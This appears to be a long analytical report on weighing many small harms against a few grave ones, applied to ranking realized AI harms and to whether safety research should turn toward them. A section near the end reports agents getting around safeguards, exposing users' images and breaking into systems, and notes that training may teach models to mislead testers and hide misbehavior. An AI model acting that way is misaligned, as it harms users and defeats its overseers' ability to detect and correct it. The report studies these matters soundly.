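If he had to choose between saving one stranger and saving five, Taurek would flip a coin to give each person an equal chance, and he would do the same for one against 50. He rejected the idea that five deaths are worse than one in themselves, rather than worse for someone, because each person who died would lose only one life. Similarly, if many people each have a minor headache, no one suffers the pain of a migraine.

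Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questioned the step from what the person at risk may do to what an outsider may do. Even if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, it doesn't obviously follow that a third person may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek had considered this example and accepted the result, because he saw nothing wrong with an outsider caring about the man's arm as much as the man does. But the man's excuse is presumably that he would lose his arm by rescuing the stranger, and since the outsider would lose nothing, there seems to be good reason to treat them differently.

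Taurek said he was not arguing for a rule to help whoever would suffer most. But he wrote that he would prevent the larger loss if the difference was great enough, and that the person facing the smaller loss should then want the same. A death and a $50 charge surely differ by enough, so C would come before A. On his view, though, it would make no difference whether one person or ten had died. He also sets aside special obligations, such as an army doctor's duty to soldiers. A regulator owes something to everyone its decisions affect, so a private owner of a drug is a poor model for it.

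### The transmitter room

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described an accident at a television station. Electrical equipment has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait.

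Scanlon thought the rescuers should act at once, however many people were watching. He defends contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In the 1998 version, the argument was roughly this:

1. Jones can object to waiting because he would be in severe pain for an hour.
2. Each viewer can object to a rescue only because he or she would miss 15 minutes of soccer.
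3. Only individuals can object, so the viewers cannot combine their complaints.
4. Jones's objection is stronger than any viewer's, so the rescuers should free him.

In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) joked that some Harvard philosophers might act now, but doubted that this matched most people's moral convictions. A more serious difficulty is that comparing people one pair at a time gives no reason to save five people instead of one, since all six have the same complaint.

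In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier treatment mistaken. He still holds that only an individual can reject a principle, but that individual must consider everyone's reasons. Suppose rescuers can save either a group of four people or a group of three, and one of the four objects to a principle that would let them save the three. The reasons of the other three members of her group balance those of the three people in the smaller group. Her own reason to live is then unopposed, so she can reject the principle. The rescuers should therefore save the larger group, and this conclusion doesn't depend on adding the deaths into one large loss.

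When the harms are unequal, Scanlon adds up only the reasons that are relevant to the decision, and their relevance depends partly on how the people are related. A broadcaster has led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, but Jones's pain is reason enough to disappoint them, so their reasons aren't counted, however many viewers there are. If the company is only scheduling maintenance, it still has an obligation to the viewers, and their number matters.

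This may make the theory circular, because it was supposed to explain moral judgments and now relies on a moral judgment about relevance. Scanlon answers that the theory is not circular where contractualism can itself settle what is relevant, as he thinks it can in the broadcaster case. He concedes that it may not always do so, and that the theory explains less as a result. He also knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh fewer greater ones.

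On this view, a $50 loss could count in one decision and not in another. The billing company took the money, so it owes each customer a refund and should consider how many customers are still waiting for one. A regulator choosing between the billing system and the fatal medical advice might rightly disregard the $50 charges.

Scanlon's paper also suggests a reply to the argument from shared risks. Discussing organ donation, he notes that a person may reasonably accept a trade for herself that others could reasonably refuse. Choosing for everyone takes away the others' option to refuse. A person may be willing to accept a slightly higher risk of death to avoid billing errors, but that doesn't show that her neighbors must accept it too.

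### Leaving out claims that are too small

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep the addition but avoid its strangest results. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete only if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off he or she would otherwise be.
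4. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. One should satisfy the largest total of the claims that count, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a test for the fourth part. A claim counts if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's strongest claim. For example, a man may spend his own money to avoid becoming paraplegic even if it could have saved a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving a life, but no number of prevented headaches can.

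In an online survey of 532 people, 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% said that neither condition could ever outweigh a death, and only 4% said that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence about the public. It does suggest that, at least among people interested in the question, more than a tiny minority reject unlimited adding.

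By Voorhoeve's test, the charges in case A don't count against a death, since nobody may let a stranger die to save $50. The lost benefits in case B probably do count, since a poor person who needs $10,000 for food and rent may presumably keep it rather than save a stranger. Case C would then rank first, with 400 years against B's 200, but B would overtake it if more than 4,000 people had lost their benefits.

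The philosopher John Halstead objects that the relevance test looks like a device for producing the desired answers. Voorhoeve replies that fit with firm judgments is part of the evidence for any moral principle, and that the test also has an independent basis in considering each person's point of view in turn.

A harder objection is that an option the regulator won't choose can change which of the others it must choose. Suppose the lost benefits in case B affect 5,000 people, for a total of 500 years, and each wrongful charge in case A counts as 0.001 years, for a total of 1,000. Suppose too that the charges can be weighed against lost benefits but not against deaths. A regulator that could address any one of the three harms must ignore the charges and choose B. If it can't do anything about the deaths, it must choose A. So it has to find out whether it could prevent the deaths before it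 can choose between A and B, even though it won't prevent them either way.

Voorhoeve answers with a case in which you may keep a spare room empty instead of taking in an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty just for your own comfort, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The promise changes what you should do even if you break it. The case shows that such a pattern can be reasonable, but not that a dying person's claim works like a promise. Mann's *The relevance view* defends the approach against Patrick Tomlin's argument that it breaks plausible rules of consistency.

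The philosophers John Broome and Daniel Hausman object that, in practice, limited aggregation seems to imply that health systems are wrong to treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve replies that some minor ailments become serious, as when a cold leads to a lung infection. The same is true of small financial losses. Suppose the $50 charge causes one customer in 1,000 to miss a rent payment and lose their home, and each of them loses half a year of healthy life as a result. The 1,000 people affected would lose 500 years in total, and their claims are large enough to count. Case A would then rank above C, so the average loss per person is not enough to decide whether a harm is trivial.

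He also points to Oregon, which in 1990 used cost-effectiveness to rank treatments for its Medicaid program for poor residents. The proposed ranking put tooth capping ahead of treatment for fatal appendicitis, which caused public outrage. The outrage is evidence of how people feel about such trades when somebody states them openly, but it can't prove that the ranking was wrong.

### Extra weight for people who are worse off

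All the totals so far treat a year of healthy life as equally important whoever loses it. Prioritarians disagree. They argue that:

1. A benefit matters more if the person who receives it would otherwise be worse off.
2. The extra weight is limited, so large gains to better-off people can still win.
3. One should produce the largest weighted total.

If the claimants in case B are poor enough for their losses to count triple, B rises from 200 to 600 and passes C. But the people who died in case C may also count as badly off, because they lost 40 years of life. If their losses count double, C rises to 800 and leads again. The order depends on whether the analyst looks at how people are doing now or at their lives as a whole.

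Because prioritarianism gives only limited extra weight to the worse off, enough headaches can still outweigh a death, although it takes more of them than under utilitarianism. Maximin, a stricter rule, avoids this by always helping the worst-off person as much as possible. Most people would find it too strict, since one death would then outrank any number of cases of paraplegia. A prioritarian could instead adopt the relevance test, and Voorhoeve's theory already makes a claim stronger when the person is badly off.

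### The UN rule and its use for AI

Companies have a practical rule to follow while philosophers disagree. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under the United Nations text, a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. It judges severity by three things:

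- *Scale:* how grave the harm is.
- *Scope:* how many people it affects.
- *Irremediable character:* how far it is impossible to restore the victims to their earlier situation.

"Severity" here therefore includes breadth. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), the official guide, explains that any one of the three can be enough to make a harm severe. Compensation matters only as far as it can restore what the person had. Companies should also consider whether delay would hurt vulnerable groups most. They must still deal with less severe harms after the more severe ones.

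Under this rule, case C should come first for prevention because death is grave and irreversible. Case A is broad, but a refund can undo most of the damage. Case B may need the fastest remedy, because repaying a benefit next week might keep a family in its home, but repaying it in two years will not. The company can no longer help the ten people who died in case C, but it can answer to their families and prevent more deaths.

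The rule includes no method for weighing scale against scope, so two companies could follow it honestly and still disagree about whether a million small losses outrank a few large ones. The guide advises companies to consult the people at risk and treats severity as relative to the other harms a company has found, which helps but doesn't settle the order.

The consultancy BSR applied the principles to AI in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), drawing on desk research, interviews and its earlier unpublished assessments. The report covers harms that have happened and harms that might, in six groups of prominent risks: discrimination, access to information, privacy, economic and social rights, bodily integrity, and freedom of thought. It recommends that when victims need a remedy from several companies, one organization should coordinate it so that the companies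 don't blame each other.

BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which gives it unusual access but makes it less independent. In *A Human Rights Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, BSR says that human rights-based assessments help set priorities but are more qualitative than quantitative. They can help a company decide that sexual deepfakes deserve urgent attention, because copies are hard to remove and the damage is hard to undo. They are much less useful for estimating how many victims there are.

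Governments have taken up the same approach. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which focuses on technology companies, has applied the principles to generative AI. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, this approach draws attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, which healthy-life measures tend to miss. In February 2026 the OECD published guidance to help companies find and address harms from the AI they develop or use. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomed the risk-based approach but criticized the guidance for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

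### What each view puts first

Applied to the three original cases, the views give these results:

| View | Ranked first | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | C, or A with the higher weight | A few hours' difference in the weight of a charge |
| Taurek | Probably C | A special obligation to other victims |
| Scanlon in 2025 | Probably C | A reason to treat the smaller losses as relevant |
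| Limited aggregation | C | More than 4,000 lost benefits, or serious knock-on harm from the charges |
| Priority to the worse off | B or C, or A with a high enough weight | How much extra weight each group gets |
| Maximin | C | Victims who are even worse off than those who died |
| UN rule | C for prevention, perhaps B for remedy | How quickly each harm becomes permanent |

Despite their philosophical dispute, all the views put C above A when a charge is given the lower weight. None supports ranking by the number of database entries, which put B first, or by the number of victims alone. Even full aggregation takes account of how much each person loses.

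A harm's high rank also doesn't always mean a regulator should act on it first. If one letter to the billing company would get a million people their money back, sending it takes almost nothing away from the effort to prevent deaths. In Voorhoeve's terms, the claims hardly compete. The choice between breadth and severity becomes difficult only when the same staff or money could go to either problem.

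Among realized AI harms, the choice between full and limited aggregation matters most for the trivial ones. Full aggregation allows enough of the everyday frustration that Reddit users describe to outweigh the four suicides reported to the Human Line Project, while limited aggregation does not. But losing one's savings to a deepfake scam, spending months in jail after a false match or being hospitalized with delusions is probably serious enough to be weighed against a death under either view. Ranking these serious harms against each other requires knowing how many people each one affects and how badly, and nobody has a reliable count for most of them.

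## Whether realized harms should redirect AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and their field grew partly out of fears of a future catastrophe. Some critics want them to focus more on harms that are already happening. The size of that change would depend on what safety researchers work on now.

### Where papers and money go

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 they slightly outnumbered papers on AI ethics, which studies problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

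Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended). Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling uncooperative AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Few dealt with present harm either:

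| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Uses audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from the definitions, under which a paper about biased language models usually counts as ethics. A paper's topic also doesn't show why a researcher chose it. Someone who studies how models work internally may hope to detect deception in future AI systems or bias in current ones.

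Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, ran a keyword search on about 18,000 papers from leading conferences in 2025 and found more than 2,000 on safety. Discrimination and false information, which they counted as safety topics, were the most common. Only ten papers concerned harm to thinking or mental health. Across all the years they searched, they found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practicing. A keyword search can miss relevant work, but even 100 papers on harm to thinking or mental health would be less than 1% of the 18,000.

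AI companies publish little research on their products after deployment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five AI companies and six US universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Eight high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The companies published about eight papers on misinformation, and the universities published 53.

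The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, not just of safety and reliability papers, which made up only 16% of the companies' output. The keyword list was also crude, since it counted any abstract with the word "financial" but left out "deepfake". The figures show that these subjects are uncommon, but not how much research addresses realized harm.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes: legal requirements, commercial incentives, how easy a harm is to identify, the appeal of quick results, and industry's influence over universities. They say their list rests heavily on their own perception. Neither team tested its explanation.

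Philanthropic funding more clearly favors work on catastrophic risks. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts AI safety donations by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, at $409 million in 2025. It forecasts about $1 billion for 2026, though that figure covers catastrophic risks in general. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving explains the growth by saying that transformative AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready.

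On the other side, ten foundations have promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, for work on AI's effects on jobs, democracy, education and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The first pooled grants came to just over $18 million, including $10 million for a later open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). These figures leave out government grants, university salaries and companies' own spending, so they don't show the overall split. Some money also serves both purposes, such as the OpenAI Foundation's program on AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats as well as AI's effects on young people.

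### What went wrong in 1,331 incidents involving children

Most safety papers test models, but most recorded harm to children seems to involve something else. Jiao and colleagues gave each of their 1,331 incidents one code for the failure most directly involved:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organization or context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behavior | 196 | 15% |
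| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

They conclude that a model can "pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm". A benchmark is a standard test that lets developers compare models. Three of their cases show what such tests can miss:

- In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not protect them. The app would have had to refuse to make the images.
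- A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. A relationship like that can become dangerous without any single message breaking a rule, and a test that scores one reply at a time will not detect it.
- At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The model's mistake was ordinary. The danger came from a procedure in which nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

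The study has no test scores for the systems involved, so its claim about benchmarks rests on argument rather than measurement. Some of the codes are also debatable. Jiao and colleagues recorded a failure of context when Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But a developer could have found that problem by testing the model with teenagers' accounts, so the case is as much a reason for better tests as for work outside the laboratory.

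Two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the researchers call these results provisional. But even if a quarter of the 779 deployment failures were really model failures, deployment would still have the largest share at 44%, while the model's share would rise to 29%.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) matched risks to young people with the available countermeasures, and separated those that researchers had only proposed from ones they had built or evaluated. The countermeasures covered the risks unevenly, so for some risks, testing existing ideas may be more useful than listing more harms.

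### The case for redirection

In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The scholars Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar appeal that year. Li and colleagues take a milder position. They accept that long-term planning needs some research on existential risk, but consider existing risks critical because these have already caused harm and will probably continue to.

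One argument for redirecting safety research toward realized harms is that they are certain. Deepfake scams, for example, already cost people their savings. The victims can be identified in many cases, so researchers can ask them what happened and courts can compensate them. Small harms also accumulate. Li and colleagues warn that damage to democracy or the environment can build up into something much more severe, in which case work on present harm also prevents a future disaster.

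The fourth argument is that work on realized harms gets better feedback. The maker of the US health care algorithm, for example, could check its revised version against patient records. A researcher working on an AI takeover has no such records and could spend years on a method that doesn't work.

Silva and Oduro object to how the field decides what counts as a catastrophe. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Most AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for action on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not on racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discriminatory harm. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and mere bias depends on who suffers rather than how severe the harm is. Their counts are consistent with that, but could also reflect a division of labor, with ethics researchers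 studying discrimination and safety researchers studying other things.

Defenders of the present priorities can answer that even when a harm is certain, more research on it may not help. Robodebt's victims needed the government to calculate debts lawfully, and it could have stopped averaging incomes without any new research. This argument is weaker for chatbot-related delusions, because nobody yet knows which design changes would help, or how much.

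### The case against

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that losing control to a more intelligent AI is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argues that other problems will not matter if everyone is dead. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, objects to pushing existential risk aside to focus on immediate harms.

Their case depends on how little people can learn about rare events from a short record. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, yet there is a 90% chance that ten years of records will contain no such disaster (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If they contain none, a ranking of realized harms would put it last. Such a ranking would also leave out harms from systems that nobody has built yet.

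But the 1% is an assumption. If the true figure were one in a million, the expected toll would be one death a year, and we couldn't determine from any record which figure was right. Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely depending on the question and who answers it, so this argument justifies some research on unprecedented dangers but doesn't establish how much.

Many effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, also ask how neglected a problem is and how tractable. Roughly:

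value of one more researcher = size of the harm × share of it that the researcher would prevent

Suppose one harm costs $10 billion a year and thousands of people already work on it, so another researcher would reduce it by 0.001%, or $100,000. A second harm costs $1 billion a year, but hardly anyone works on it, so a new researcher would reduce it by 0.1%, or $1 million. The new researcher should then work on the smaller harm.

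Neither kind of research is clearly more neglected. Ten papers on mental health and cognition in a year is very few, but Silva and Oduro found only 11 on evaluating dangerous capabilities in six years. Their count may understate that work, because companies and government institutes often publish such evaluations outside conferences.

Technical safety work seems more tractable than work on realized harms, but a problem can look intractable mainly because nobody has yet built datasets and tests for it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a common complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on. Chalkidis and Søgaard's account of software that detects toxic language suggests a good reply. The software improved because the subject attracted attention early and people built datasets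 and tests for it.

Another objection is that malicious use accounts for about 40% of incidents in the databases, and police, banks and lawmakers may be better placed to stop it than AI researchers are. Even Li and colleagues, who want more attention to existing harms, call for prioritizing non-technical measures such as disclosure, education and regulation. This supports spending more to help today's victims, but not necessarily moving machine-learning researchers to that work.

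The best argument for directing safety research at realized harms is that legal enforcement often comes too late or fails to identify the offender. A prosecutor can punish the student who made a fake nude image, but only the toolmaker could have blocked it. Engineers still have to find safeguards that work after people download and modify a model, which is a research problem. But for wrongful benefit decisions, the objection that the remedy is law rather than research seems largely right.

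### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

Misbehavior by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, was supposedly a future danger, but records of it began to appear in 2026. In September, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had done things evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around safeguards. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests meant to provoke misbehavior. Some attempts failed, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

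As with car crashes, the number of incidents depends on exposure, which here includes the number of test runs. Mills's sources said companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. At a 2% rate of misbehavior, a million runs would produce 20,000 incidents. More testing would raise that number without making the models more dangerous.

In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) asked about the incidents outside the "most" considered harmless. The question is fair, since even 1% of 20,000 incidents would be 200 harmful cases. Agents had already exposed some users' images and broken into other organizations' systems. Those cases belong in a ranking of realized harms, with their victims counted like those of any other harm.

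The rest do not count as realized harms, because nobody has shown that they damaged anything. Under the OECD's definitions they are at most hazards, and a failed attempt inside a sealed test may not even qualify as one. Adding 20,000 of them to a list of incidents would make agents look like the worst AI problem only because agents were tested so often.

Unlike a ranking of realized harms, a research agenda aims to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. It should list warnings separately and record how often the behavior occurs per run, whether it also appears in ordinary use, what stopped it and how bad the result could have been. OpenAI evidently thought the warnings serious enough to pause training of its most capable models.

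Such a list needs better records than companies are now required to keep. GovAI recommends that developers preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible, and cover incidents that occur during training and internal use. It also suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. A drop in warnings could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they have become better at hiding what they do.

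These incidents give some support to people who studied runaway agents early, since a ranking of harms from 2024 would have given little reason to do so. After a swarm of agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI turned to two main outside groups for help, one of which was Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient Giving had helped to start (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The expertise existed when a company needed it, but one example can't show that advance research is useful in general, and hiring a group doesn't prove that its earlier work was decisive.

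Advocates of redirection can point out that researchers now have thousands of real transcripts from the same events to learn from. Those advocates had said that work on future dangers lacked this kind of feedback.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The dispute would matter less if people could worry about both kinds of risk at once. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

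Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their estimated effects on views of *immediate* risks were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
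| Likelihood (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction should produce negative estimates, and only one estimate was negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of hypotheses, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In that study, people in every group considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

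The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That overstates the evidence, because participants could rate both risks highly, while a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

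Publication counts are a rough measure of institutional priorities. Safety's share of conference papers grew about 13-fold, while ethics kept a share of 5% to 7% and its yearly total rose from 318 papers to 1,213. Ethics research therefore did not shrink overall as safety research grew. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025, and nobody knows how much ethics research would have grown without competition from safety.

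Cutting funding for work on catastrophic AI risks doesn't automatically increase funding for work on realized harms. Much depends on what donors would do with the money instead. Coefficient Giving's program for new AI safety organizations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risks. If its donors lost interest in those risks, they might give to global health rather than to victims of deepfakes.

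### Research that serves both aims

Some projects would be worth funding on either view. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found a large body of safety work on practical problems in current systems, including their resistance to attack. Roytburg and Miller point to two topics that safety and ethics researchers study under different names: interpretability (or transparency) and the oversight of advanced AI (or accountability for its decisions). Yet in their network of 4,564 researchers, 83% of collaborations were within one field.

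Safety research can share a topic with a realized harm without helping to reduce it. Interpretability could help an auditor explain why a hiring tool rejects older applicants, but only if someone applies it to a tool that employers use. That seems to happen rarely, since fewer than 1% of safety papers use evidence from deployed systems.

Access to such systems would therefore help both fields. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies running high-risk applications release privacy-protected records of how their systems operate, along with details of each model version. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. The same records could reveal a biased decision, an addictive pattern of use or early signs of a dangerous attack on a model's safeguards. Companies would need some protection from lawsuits to agree, and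 that protection could leave victims worse off unless it were narrow.

Tests that follow a whole interaction are another candidate. Jiao and colleagues want safety evaluations to cover entire sessions because emotional dependence develops over weeks. Agents pose a similar problem, since a long task can go wrong through a series of steps that each look harmless. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, could protect a user whose chatbot confirms a delusion and also help developers who need an honest answer from a model about its own work.

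Researchers should also check whether safety measures themselves cause harm. Silva and Oduro list several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, disadvantage people who write in African American English. Ethics researchers published those results, but the people who build the filters are the ones who can fix them.
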